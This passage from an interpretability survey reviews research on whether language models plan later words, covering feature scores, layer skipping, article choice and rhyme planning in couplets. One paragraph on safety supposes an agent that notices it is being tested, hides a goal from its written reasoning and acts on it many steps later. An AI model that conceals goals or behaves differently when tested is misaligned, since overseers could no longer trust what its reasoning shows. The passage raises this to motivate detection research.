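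where the loss is the next-token loss for the direct part and the sum of later losses for the pre-cached part. The proof treats M × Mᵀ as a single number, which cancels when one influence is divided by the other. What remains is the change to the feature times a slope, and for a small change this approximates the rise in loss that removing the feature causes. If the model's original predictions match the true frequencies of the text, the average rise in loss equals the KL divergence. The ratio of influences then becomes Q.

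In general, M × Mᵀ is a matrix and does not cancel, and no real model predicts text perfectly. Q is therefore only a rough guide to how training produced a feature, and Rofin and colleagues limit it to the region around the finished model. Q also leaves out the shared part of the gradient. These limits don't matter if we use Q only to describe what happens when someone removes the feature from the trained model.

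### Which features in Gemma 2 have late effects?

Rofin and colleagues calculated Q for Gemma 2 2B. They took the features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites each state at layer 15 as a sum of a few features. For each feature, they chose varied texts that activated it strongly, removed it where it was most active, and compared predictions with and without it over ten further tokens. They dropped features with little effect on any of these tokens, which left 14,565 of about 16,400.

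The scores ranged from 0.002 to 13,711. A feature for class and method definitions in programs scored highest, and features for control flow, function calls, software licences and colons also scored very high. This makes sense for something like a class definition, since the syntax may fix the next token while the following lines depend on being inside a class.

Code features were also common among the lowest scores. The lowest-scoring feature responds to web-page code that refers to scripts and stylesheets, and others near the bottom respond to compiler directives. Features for the word "An" and for French pronouns scored low too. Rofin and colleagues used a language model to label each feature as formal (related to code, mathematics, syntax or text structure) or not, based on machine-written descriptions. The formal features' scores were more spread out in both directions. One standard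 deviation corresponded to a factor of about 5 in Q for formal features and 3.4 for the others.

Another experiment strengthened features while the model wrote text from scratch. Strengthening high-Q features led to more code and punctuation than average, and strengthening low-Q features had no similar effect. This supports a connection between high Q and code, but any feature that responds to code might make the model write more of it when strengthened.

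The extreme scores may also arise because code alternates between tokens that are almost certain and tokens that are hard to predict. If the next token is certain to be a bracket, removing any feature will barely change the prediction, and dividing by that tiny change makes Q enormous. A high score may then reflect the position more than the feature. Rofin and colleagues average Q over texts, which makes this worse. Suppose nine texts each have a Q of 1, and the tenth has a next-token divergence of 0.00001 and a later divergence of 0.1, giving a Q of 10,000. The average is then about 1,000. Dividing the average later divergence by the average next-token divergence would reduce this problem.

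A longer window adds more terms to the ratio's numerator, so scores from windows of different lengths are not comparable. A short window can also miss the effect. Ten tokens may cover the rest of a short line of verse, but a sales assistant's hidden aim could easily affect the output much later.

Rofin and colleagues then tested whether high-Q features are the ones that let probes predict future tokens. They trained linear probes to predict tokens up to five places ahead and measured how closely each feature aligned with the main directions the probes used. This alignment correlated negatively with Q at every distance, so features that mainly affect later tokens contributed less to predicting future tokens than features that mainly affect the next one.

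They interpret this as strong evidence that look-ahead probes rely on breadcrumbs. It is weaker evidence against planning, because a map trained on general text learns what helps on average, and a feature that matters only inside a class definition would add little. A feature can also affect later text without indicating a particular word, for example by representing how deeply code is indented. Look-ahead probes and interventions may therefore identify different features, and a researcher who uses probes to decide where to intervene could miss the features whose effects appear latest.

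### Skipping a layer at earlier positions

Researchers can apply the same comparison to a whole layer without choosing a feature. Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B at earlier positions and found that skipping a layer in the upper half hardly affected later positions.

One of their measures was how much each higher layer's own update changed:

*relative change = size of (new update − original update) / size of original update*

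They took the largest value over all later positions and prompts, because a model might use a layer only rarely. This makes the finding that the upper half of the layers had almost no effect more convincing than an average would, though the sample of problems was small.

Csordás and colleagues ran a variant close to path patching, in which they removed one layer's contribution from the input of a single higher layer and did not let the change spread further. When they measured only later positions, a few layer pairs stood out. They interpret these pairs as mechanisms that span several tokens, like the one in the "Ada Lovelace" example.

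They also tested whether the model relies more on its upper layers for later tokens when problems are harder, as it might if it prepared more elaborate intermediate results for them. They compared mathematics problems of different difficulty and questions that require different numbers of facts, with 20 examples at each level. The layers that mattered for later tokens were about equally deep at every level.

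Skipping one layer at a time can miss an effect because of backups, just as removing one head at a time can. If two neighbouring layers in the upper half store similar information, skipping just one may change little even though later tokens use that information. Skipping several upper layers together at earlier positions would test this.

The pattern also appears in models trained on proteins. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to seven families of these models, using 40 protein sequences for the main experiments. In most families, skipping later layers had little effect on other positions, and the contrast with earlier layers usually grew with model size. ESM3 was an exception, because its earliest layers had the weakest effects.

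Only two of the seven families, ProGen2 and ProGen3, generate proteins from left to right, as language models generate text. For the others, Siji and colleagues hid some amino acids, skipped a layer at random positions and measured the effect on hidden amino acids elsewhere, which could be earlier or later in the sequence. ProGen2 and ProGen3 both showed the usual pattern, though in ProGen3 it was not stronger in larger models.

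## Does a plan for a later word also change the next one?

An experiment can show that a state affects a later word, but many researchers want more evidence before they call the state a plan. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to write that word or concept later than the next token. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to write text that prepares for the word.

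The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" illustrates the difference between forward and backward planning. A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing this representation may stop it from writing "Austin" after "is", which would be forward planning. It would be backward planning only if the representation also made the model write "is". That is unlikely, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

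The first condition excludes text like "0, 2, 4, 6", where a probe can predict later tokens that the model has not planned. The second comes from the ordinary meaning of planning, which is working out the steps to a goal. For a model that writes one token at a time, those steps are the words before the goal word. If a representation doesn't affect those words, it may be a goal, but the model is not yet doing anything to reach it.

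Backward planning therefore has to change some word before the goal word, but not necessarily the next word. Suppose a model represents "night" at a line break and then writes "and hoped that dawn would end the night". If the representation helps the model choose "dawn", it meets both conditions. If it stays unused in the cache until the model has written "the", and only then makes "night" more likely, it meets only the first. Neither condition requires it to affect "and", because a later position could read it from the cache and use it to choose "dawn".

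### Why "accountant" makes a model write "an"

Hanna and Ameisen's main task requires planning only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the correct article is "an" only because "accountant" should follow. The researchers used 458 such descriptions of professions and objects, generated by Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They filtered the descriptions by hand and rewrote some. They tested five sizes of Qwen3 that had transcoders available. A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they scored the two articles separately. Every model wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

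A second task used subtraction. For example, the prompt describes two cats, one of which leaves, and the model has to continue "Now, there" with "is" or "are". The table shows how often each model produced the less common form when that form was correct.

| Parameters | "an" | "is" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | never | almost never |
| 4 billion | sometimes | slightly less than chance |
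| 8 billion | more often | always |
| 14 billion | over 80% | always |

The small models could do the subtraction but did not use the result to choose the verb. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, these models still gave the right number, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

In an attribution graph for the 14-billion-parameter model's "an", features for "accountant" are already active at "is". They feed features that promote words beginning with "acc", and these feed features that promote "an". To test such planning features across the dataset, Hanna and Ameisen selected them automatically. Each had to be active at the last token of the prompt and either promote the expected noun through the unembedding or respond to that noun in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most.

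Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely on prompts a model had answered correctly. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely on prompts it had got wrong, while multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. Neither intervention had much effect on prompts that required "a", probably because the models write "a" by default.

Amplification also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they have at least part of the mechanism. When these models failed, far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded. They seem to fail partly because they activate the plan too weakly, rather than because they can't use one.

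A simpler possible explanation for the effect on "an" is that the direction for "accountant" overlaps with the unembedding's direction for "an". If the rest of the model gives "a" a logit of 3 and "an" a logit of 2, "an" has a 27% probability when only those two words are considered. If the overlap adds 2 to the logit of "an", that probability rises to 73%. The same rise could occur if "accountant" activates a separate feature that promotes "an", but only this second explanation involves the model using the noun to work out the article.

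Hanna and Ameisen distinguished the two by changing the planning features while holding all the model's other features fixed. This blocks effects that pass through other features but leaves the effect of any overlap intact. The effects became much weaker. Setting the planning features to zero did less harm, and amplifying them hurt as often as it helped. Overlap may therefore contribute a little but cannot account for the main result.

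Another objection is that a model might treat "an accountant" as one long word and so have nothing to plan. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where they found a similar mechanism. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* also found that the part of the following word's representation that encodes its sound affects the choice of article.

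The mechanism does not extend to every kind of agreement. In Spanish, where the noun's gender determines whether the article is "el" or "la", no model produced "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it. The models had few planning features for these prompts, and changing them had little effect. Chinese nouns take different measure words, roughly like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Using only ten sentences, Hanna and Ameisen swapped the planning features between pairs of prompts. The measure word changed to the expected one in 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the best.

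The main experiments measured only the article. In a separate test, Hanna and Ameisen amplified the same features while the models continued children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. The researchers take this as more evidence that the features do not promote articles directly. The result also suggests that a planned noun's effect on the article depends on context, because strongly amplifying the "accountant" features in the stories often produced the word without an article.

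In the accountant example, the plan to say "accountant" changes the next word to "an", so an attribution graph rooted at "an" can reveal the plan. The example is good evidence of planning, but poor evidence that a model keeps plans that methods centred on the next token would miss.

### Longer preparation is rare

Rhyming couplets give a model more room to prepare a later word. Hanna and Ameisen gave each model 985 first lines and had it write a second line for each. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

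Attribution graphs rooted at the rhyming word showed that most of the computation behind it happens near the end of the second line. There, features that indicate an approaching line end make attention heads attend to the end of the first line. The heads bring forward features for the rhyme sound, which promote a suitable word. When the researchers amplified the line-end features early in the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens too soon. Some produced several rhymes in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

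To test for forward planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and inserted strong ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is fairly high given that they rhyme correctly only about 60% of the time without intervention. The words before the rhyme changed too, and in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters they changed more than random sampling would explain.

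But a change in those words does not show that they set up the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the changed line, then asked the model to complete each while they continued to steer it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme equally often from both. When they stopped steering, the changed line still led to the *original* rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The inserted features changed the words before the rhyme without making the new rhyme fit better, so they found forward planning but little backward planning.

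A few graphs contained features for a particular upcoming word, often before a stock phrase such as "in the night". The researchers amplified these features in short fragments of children's stories and checked whether the word appeared, whether the text made sense up to that point, and whether the preceding words had adapted to it. "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night", and amplifying features for "dream" could produce "a recurring dream". At best, 10% of the outputs passed all three checks. The result also depended on how strongly the researchers amplified the features.

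Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to make models prepare further ahead. If a model fails to predict "an" during pretraining, the training text still contains "an", so the mistake does not make "accountant" harder to predict. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs has to continue from its mistakes, and may therefore learn to plan more. The experiments did not test this. They also covered only models of up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest models of 2026. Backward planning was improving with size.

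### Two tests applied to computer code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, tried to detect planning automatically. They used features from sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, in its base version and a version trained to follow instructions. For each word the model was predicting, they asked whether a feature at an earlier position represented a planned later word. A feature had to pass two tests:

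1. *Future-token encoding*: when researchers multiply the feature's direction by the unembedding, the later word is among the highest-scoring tokens.
2. *Precursor influence*: subtracting the feature changes the word the model is now predicting and at least one word between it and the goal, and removes the goal word from the output.

If a feature passed the first test but affected the goal word only immediately before the model wrote it, they called this *improvisation*. They left a case undecided if the goal word was already in the prompt or the intervention made the output nonsense.

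Nainani and colleagues applied the method to 60 short programming problems that the instruction-trained model could solve. They found planning in 13, improvisation in 11 and no clear answer in the other 36. The model switched between the two even within one program. The base model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. The researchers think instruction training improves the choice between plans that the base model can already form. They selected all 60 problems because the instruction-trained model could solve them, so the planning problems may also just have been harder.

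In one problem, the model has to sort pairs by their second element, so its code later contains the index "1". While it predicts the comma before the sorting rule, an earlier feature already promotes "1". Subtracting the feature makes the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and "1" never appears.

This fits a plan for "1", but the second test doesn't establish one. Closing the bracket leaves out the sorting rule, so "1" would disappear whatever had caused the closing bracket. Once an intervention changes one word, later words often change because the model reads the changed word, and the other parts of the test may then be met automatically. The test also doesn't check whether the original words were good preparation for the goal. This matters because in Hanna and Ameisen's couplets, the intermediate words changed without making the new rhyme fit better.

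Another example is less convincing as planning. For a program that computes tetrahedral numbers, the researchers traced a plan for the "2" in the formula back to a first-layer feature at the word "find" in the prompt. The benchmark phrases such tasks as "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number", so at "find" the model had probably not yet read which kind of number to find. Subtracting the feature may have changed how the model understood the instruction rather than removed a plan. Nainani and colleagues also report features that pass both tests even though only one of each feature's ten highest-scoring tokens relates to the task.

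The first test can also miss plans, because it reads features the way the logit lens does. A feature for a rhyme sound may promote word fragments without ranking any particular rhyme highly. In Hanna and Ameisen's Spanish task, the few planning features they found responded to the *English* word for the noun. A low-layer feature may promote a word only after higher layers have transformed its output, and a feature for a general aim may not correspond to any one word. Hanna and Ameisen's selection rule avoids some of these problems because it also uses the texts that activate a feature.

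This affects what Nainani and colleagues can conclude about poetry. They gave Gemma a line ending in "grab it", and it produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no planning, because features that promote "habit" mattered only at the last word. But the graph also contained features for speech sounds. If one of these had carried the rhyme forward from the first line, it would probably have failed the first test. The result is therefore much weaker evidence against an early plan for the sound of "habit" than against an early plan for the word itself.

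To save time, the researchers first discard features that contribute little to the word the model is now predicting, so their search also cannot find a state that has no effect on the output until the goal word. This filter is consistent with their definition, which requires an effect on the word being predicted. The search could even miss a plan that affects "dawn" and "night" if the researchers ran it only on the prediction of "and".

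### What should count as planning?

Some researchers use the word "planning" much more broadly. Dong and colleagues say that a model plans its response if a probe on the prompt can predict some property of that response with more than trivial accuracy. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, also treat predictability as planning. They had two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, each write 69 sequences of 60 guesses at people's heights, then used the models' states to predict numbers about three guesses ahead. Late in the sequences, the predictions accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in one model's numbers and close to 100% in the other's. They interpret this as the models settling on a plan as they read more of their own output.

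However, the models always chose their most probable token, which often makes text repetitive. If the guesses fell into a regular pattern such as 0, 2, 4, 6, later numbers would be easy to predict even if the models had not planned them. Changing the states and checking whether the later numbers changed would be a better test.

Ma and Rui take a middle position. They call a state a causally active planning site only if replacing it redirects a future rhyme; it isn't enough that a probe can read the rhyme from the state. This criterion is close to the forward condition and doesn't require any effect on the words in between.

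The pre-caching that Wu and colleagues study is almost the opposite of backward planning, because it does not help the current prediction. The "accountant" feature helps the model predict "an", so it is not pre-cached. The table compares the definitions on three examples.

| State | A probe could predict later text | Pre-caching | Forward planning | Backward planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The latest number in 0, 2, 4, 6 | yes | no | no | no |
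| "Austin", held at "Texas" and used after "is" | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "accountant", held at "is" and used to choose "an" | yes | no | yes | yes |

Definitions also affect how common planning seems to be. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) require both forward and backward effects for successful planning, yet they call planning universal in models with at least one billion parameters. They do so partly because steering 23 models towards a different answer to a question also shifted the models' choice between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen found reliable success on their article task only at 14 billion parameters. The two results are compatible because a model may respond to a plan that researchers insert even if it seldom forms one strongly enough by itself. The middle sizes of Qwen3 responded in this way when researchers amplified their planning features.

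The best argument for the strict definition is that it makes a claim of planning easy to refute. If changing the supposed plan does not alter the words that lead to the goal, or those words do not suit the goal, the claim fails. A definition based on prediction alone would count nearly any predictable text as planned.

Even the strict definition can seem too broad to someone who expects planning to involve comparing options. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, for example, expect a good planner to keep several possible futures in mind before it commits to one. Choosing "an" because "accountant" comes next doesn't require that comparison.

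It can also be too narrow, because some goals need no preparation. A model can write "Austin" after "is" without changing any earlier word, and almost any description of a small, curious animal could end in "fox". When researchers find no backward planning in such cases, this may reflect the task more than the model's ability.

The narrowness matters most for safety. Hanna and Ameisen study planning partly because a model might pursue a goal that it doesn't reveal in its written reasoning. An agent that recognises that it is being tested, keeps listing files as usual and later leaves the password folder closed may have stored its reason for that choice many steps earlier. If the stored state changed nothing the agent did in between, it would fail the backward condition, even though it determined the later choice.

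## Where is a planned rhyme held, and do later words draw on it?

To rhyme the second line of a couplet with the first, a model needs information about how the first line ended. Attention heads could fetch it by reading the first line's last word just before the model writes the rhyme. Alternatively, the model could work out the sound it needs, or even the word, before it starts the second line, and store the result for use later in the line. Researchers have looked for this stored result mainly at the line break, the last position before the second line.

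### Planning "rabbit" at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues began this research in 2025 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break. Features at "it" activated features for rhyming with the sound of that word, which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These fed features at the end of the second line that promote "rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, finding a word that fit both the rhyme and the subject only when it reached the end of the line.

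To check the graph, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break. The model then wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit", so the words before the rhyme changed too. A second graph, rooted at "like", suggests this happened because the "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons, which led to "like a".

They also injected features for "rabbit" and "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the second line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green," which does not rhyme. A word feature at the line break can therefore shape a whole line, but this experiment does not show that the model normally has one there. The researchers found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, their transcoder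 may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned a word. The features may also represent something broader than a word, since one of the displayed successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare".

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one token position at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. Several later studies have looked for the same pattern in open models.

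### Steering one token in 23 open models

Maar and colleagues used a simpler intervention that needs no transcoder. They chose ten families of rhymes, such as words that rhyme with "night" and words that rhyme with "lake". For each pair of families, they averaged a model's states over 85 first lines of each kind and calculated

*steering vector = 1.5 × (average state for the new rhyme − average state for the old rhyme)*

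They added this vector at one layer and one position, either the first line's last word or the line break, and let the model write the second line. The 23 models came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and had 1 to 32 billion parameters. At the best position and layer, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed correctly without steering.

Every model responded to steering at the last word, usually in the lower layers. Only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B also responded strongly at the line break, where steering worked best in the middle layers.

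Steering at the last word of the first line has the same effect as rewriting the line to end in "lake" instead of "night". Any model that rhymes has to use that word, so steering there does not show that the model has chosen anything in advance. The token at the line break has no sound, so if changing the state there changes the rhyme, later positions can use rhyme information stored at the line break.

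Maar and colleagues found a similar contrast without steering. In Gemma 2 9B, one sparse autoencoder feature is active on words that rhyme with "night" and at the line break after such a word, but not at the line break after the second line, where no further rhyme is needed. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the words but not especially active at the line break.

The stored information seems to represent the sound more than a particular word. When the researchers steered between the rhyming words "night" and "light", the chance that the model produced the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that planning a specific word may require a larger model.

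### Do the words in between prepare for the rhyme?

To test whether models choose the earlier words of a line to lead to its rhyme, Maar and colleagues took second lines such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick" and removed the last word. They also removed the first line, so that nothing in the prompt called for a rhyme, and had the model complete what was left. If the model had chosen the earlier words without regard to the rhyme, those words should not make a rhyme with "trick" more likely.

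In every model, the original rhyme came back more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often the other rhyme families appeared. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme at a similar rate. This is good evidence of preparation, though a model could get the same result by ending its line as soon as a rhyming word fit. The words just before the rhyme would then favour it without any preparation.

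Because nothing else in the prompt calls for a rhyme, this is a clearer test of the intermediate words than the one in which Hanna and Ameisen found little preparation in Qwen3.

Maar and colleagues also traced how the rhyme reaches those words in Gemma 2 9B. They steered at the line break and looked for points in the second line where the model's prediction changed sharply. After "And stood for years, enduring", for example, the model normally favoured "every trick", but steering towards words that rhyme with "pain" made it favour "sun and rain". They then stopped steering and copied in only the outputs that two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, had produced under steering. In the four couplets they tested, this reproduced 59% to 93% of the change in preference between the two continuations.

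At every token in the second line, both heads attend to the first line's last word and to the line break, but they contribute much to the prediction only at certain positions, usually towards the end. Feedforward blocks in layers 30 to 39 then turn the rhyme information into a choice of word. Because the text up to that point was the same with and without steering, the effect must have come through the cache. A rhyme stored at the line break can therefore influence the words that lead up to it.

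An experiment on Gemma 3 27B tested whether the model needs both the last word and the line break to rhyme. When the researchers blocked attention to both, the model could no longer rhyme well. When they blocked only one, it still rhymed and prepared for the rhyme well, though it prepared best with neither blocked. Since the model could rhyme without attention to the last word, the line break must have held enough information to produce the rhyme. This is useful evidence because the researchers had not inserted that information themselves.

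The experiments on questions used 20 pairs of answer nouns, such as "eye" and "heart", and steering changed the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models. When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering produced the other noun much less often than a question about it did. The researchers suggest that in such cases the planned answer is spread over several positions.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers tested whether steering changed a later word only by changing the words before it. One question says there were seven keys and four were lost, and the answer begins "Now there". Steering towards the answer "1" made Gemma 3 27B write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they instead added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the verb alone could not account for the change in the number. This was one of the best cases, and steering seldom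 changed the number in the full set of questions.

### Many models store the rhyme, but one depends on it

Ma and Rui used probes and activation patching to test whether models other than Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B store a rhyme at the line break without using it. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the second line's rhyming word from a single hidden state, then compared the probes' accuracy at the line break and at the first token of the second line.

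The line break's advantage grew with model size. In Gemma 3, it rose from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. It was also clear in the largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, but indistinguishable from zero in those families' models with up to 8 billion parameters. A rhyme is therefore relatively easy to read at the line break in several large models.

For the patching experiment, Ma and Rui used five pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". At every layer, they replaced the state at one position with the state from the other line, and they sampled 20 continuations per pair. The table shows how often the model produced the other line's rhyme.

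| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B responded strongly at the line break. When Ma and Rui replaced one layer at a time, the highest rate at the line break was 63%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%. The rate varied from 40% to 90% between pairs of lines, so the estimate from five pairs is rough. A separate steering experiment with more data produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time in the best layers.

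In Gemma 3 27B, replacing the state at the line's last word, "fright", worked well for changing the rhyme in early layers but much less from about layer 30, where replacing the state at the line break began to work. Ma and Rui describe this as a handoff. Before layer 30, the rhyme depends mainly on the state at "fright". After attention heads copy the information to the line break, later words rely mostly on that copy.

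Ma and Rui then looked for the heads that make the copy. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attended from the line break to the last word. The top three put between 95% and 99% of their attention on that word, but patching only these three had almost no effect. Patching the five heads from the path patching experiment produced the new rhyme 57% of the time. Adding more of the ranked heads eventually lowered the rate, to 32% with fifteen. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect. The exact number of heads is uncertain because there were so few couplets and sets of five to nine heads all scored between 44% and 57%.

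These heads attend almost entirely to "fright", so they may be copying that word or its sound instead of choosing a new word. The experiment counted any word that rhymed with "fear" as a success, so it cannot show whether the line break holds a specific word such as "appear" or only the sound that the rhyme should have.

### Steering just before the rhyme

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, reported a planning site in two much smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. "Prolepsis" is Jacopin's term for a decision that a model makes in early layers and does not revise in later ones. One prompt ends "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage", and the next word should complete the rhyme. Jacopin suppressed transcoder features for words like "about" and injected one for "around", at one position at a time. Doing this at the last position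 before the missing word raised the probability of "around" from about one in twenty million to 46%, while doing it at other positions barely changed the probability.

The first version of the paper, from April, presented this as a replication of the result in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Jacopin corrected that claim in July, because injecting the feature worked at the end of the prompt but had no effect at the line break. At the end of the prompt, the rhyme is the next token, so the injected feature can promote it directly without a plan.

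Later controls support this explanation. When Jacopin injected ten random features into each of three model and transcoder combinations, 25 of the 30 had their largest effect on their own word at the final position. The position with the largest effect is therefore where a feature can most easily change the next word, not where the model decides on a rhyme. The features themselves also mattered, since the chosen rhyme features had much larger effects than random ones in two of the three combinations.

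The paper also reported that six other methods failed to redirect rhymes in Gemma 2 2B, which seems to conflict with the success of Maar and colleagues. Four of the six used transcoder features that Jacopin had selected in other ways. The other two, activation patching and steering with the difference between two rhyme groups, resembled the methods that worked elsewhere. The target word did not become the model's most likely next word in any test.

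Jacopin gives two explanations. The first is that the criterion was too strict, because a large rise in a word's probability counted as a failure if another word stayed ahead. The second is that the methods added a new rhyme without suppressing the old one. The second explanation cannot explain the failure of the difference vector, which subtracts the old rhyme group as it adds the new one.

Where the researchers intervened and what they counted as success probably matter more. Jacopin intervened at the end of an unfinished line, while the original rhyme word remained in the cache, and looked for one particular word. Maar and colleagues could change the state at the rhyme word itself, let the model write a whole line and accept any word in the new rhyme family. Ma and Rui's patching also worked at the rhyme word in small models, redirecting 59% of rhymes in the 1-billion-parameter Llama.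 The failure of Jacopin's six methods therefore doesn't show that rhyme planning can't be detected without a transcoder, and the corrected paper limits its claim to the methods it tested.

Ending the prompt just before the rhyme also left the model little to plan. In *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), Jacopin therefore ended the prompt at a line break, steered the models at that point and let them write the whole next line. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of 703 of 720 lines, and of none without steering. The rhyme usually stayed the same, as in "Around the town, she went about."

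With steering, the number of lines ending in the injected rhyme rose slightly, from 21 to 38, but mostly because some lines repeated the injected word or a word like it. When Jacopin excluded lines where "around" had appeared before the last word, 20 lines ended in the rhyme without steering and 4 with it. Steering at the line break never reliably changed the rhyme across 8,640 lines and four combinations of models and transcoders.

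These features might have been the wrong ones. Jacopin had selected them because they promote particular output words, so they were likely to change the next word whether or not the model had a plan. Jacopin also ran a test that did not depend on features, using pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line. When the whole state at the following line break was replaced with the other poem's, at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, the other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines. It appeared in 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

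The states at the line break differed between the paired poems, so they contained some information about the word that ended the line. But changing that information had no detectable effect on the rhyme, a result that agrees with Ma and Rui's for small models. Nainani and colleagues also found no early plan when Gemma 2 2B completed the carrot couplet that Lindsey and colleagues used.

### The old word, its sound or a new word

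The studies disagree less once we separate what a model might store from where it stores it.

| Stored information | Position | Evidence | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old rhyme word | End of the first line | Changing the state there changes the rhyme | Most models tested |
| At least the sound of the rhyme | Line break | Changing the state there changes the rhyme | Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B |
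| Candidate new words | Line break | Features for "rabbit" and "habit" influence the line | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

The old word is in the cache whether or not the model plans. If attention heads read it only when the second line is about to end, the model is improvising. If they read it earlier and use it to choose words such as "enduring every", the model is preparing for the rhyme, even if it stores nothing at the line break. So the model may still be planning when changing the state at the line break has no effect, because that result shows only that the change does not redirect the rhyme while the old word remains available.

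This also explains why steering worked only at the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku but worked at the last word in open models. Lindsey and colleagues changed features for possible new words, which were active only at the line break, whereas Maar and colleagues changed the representation of the old rhyme. In Haiku, too, features at "it", the last word of the first line, fed the rhyme features at the line break, so that word mattered even though injecting "green" there had no effect.

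Gemma 2 9B uses the line break, while Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B do not appear to, so model size cannot fully explain the difference. Tokenization does not explain it either. Gemma gives a comma and the following line break separate tokens, whereas Qwen and Llama combine them. But the smaller Gemma 3 models also separate them and do not respond at the line break. Training or other design details may matter.

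It is also possible that Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 70B store a usable copy at the line break but rely on the old word when the two conflict, as they do when the line break is patched. Blocking attention to the old word during the second line would be a better test. If the model could still rhyme, the line break would have to contain enough information on its own. Maar and colleagues report this test only for Gemma 3 27B.

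### What happens to the very next word?

None of these studies reports how much a state that successfully redirects a later rhyme also changes the next-token prediction. The couplets are therefore evidence that these states affect later output, but they do not show that the effect on the next token is small.

Lindsey and colleagues measured the last word and traced the influence of "rabbit" on "like", but they give no figures for the first word, "His". Seven of the eight altered lines they show alongside the originals begin with a different word. The injected feature might have caused this, but random sampling could also change the first word.

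Maar and colleagues come closer, because they kept the second line fixed, counted how many predictions within it changed substantially under steering, and measured how early the first such change came. They do not give a separate figure for the first word. In their experiments on questions, the text "Answer:" comes between the question and the article, so the change from "an" to "a" is not an effect on the next token either.

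In the prompts Ma and Rui list, the second line already has its opening words, such as "and hoped that". This makes the later effect more convincing, because changes to those words cannot have produced the new rhyme. But it also means the model's prediction of the line's first word never affects the text, and Ma and Rui do not report whether that prediction changed.

Jacopin measured both effects. Injecting a feature at the line break nearly always changed the first word of the new line and left the rhyme unchanged, the opposite of what a plan that stays hidden until the end of the line would do. Even replacing the natural state had a small effect on the first word, which was the other poem's rhyme word in 33 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the replacement.

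Gemma 3 27B would be the best model for the missing measurement. Researchers could replace the state at the line break, measure the KL divergence for the first word of the second line, and let the model finish the line to see whether the rhyme changes. They could also keep the original second line fixed and measure the divergence at each later word. If the rhyme changed but the prediction for the first word barely did, the line break would hold information that mainly affects later text. A large change in the first-word prediction would instead suggest that the model starts using the rhyme immediately.

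## Has such computation been traced from start to finish?

Nobody knows in advance what a model writing a couplet should store at the line break. In some other tasks, researchers do know the intermediate result, such as which part of a picture contains the answer. They can then check where this result first appears, how it reaches the output and what happens when they replace it. Gandikota and colleagues give the most complete account of this kind, for a model that answers questions about images.

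### Finding the letter inside the star

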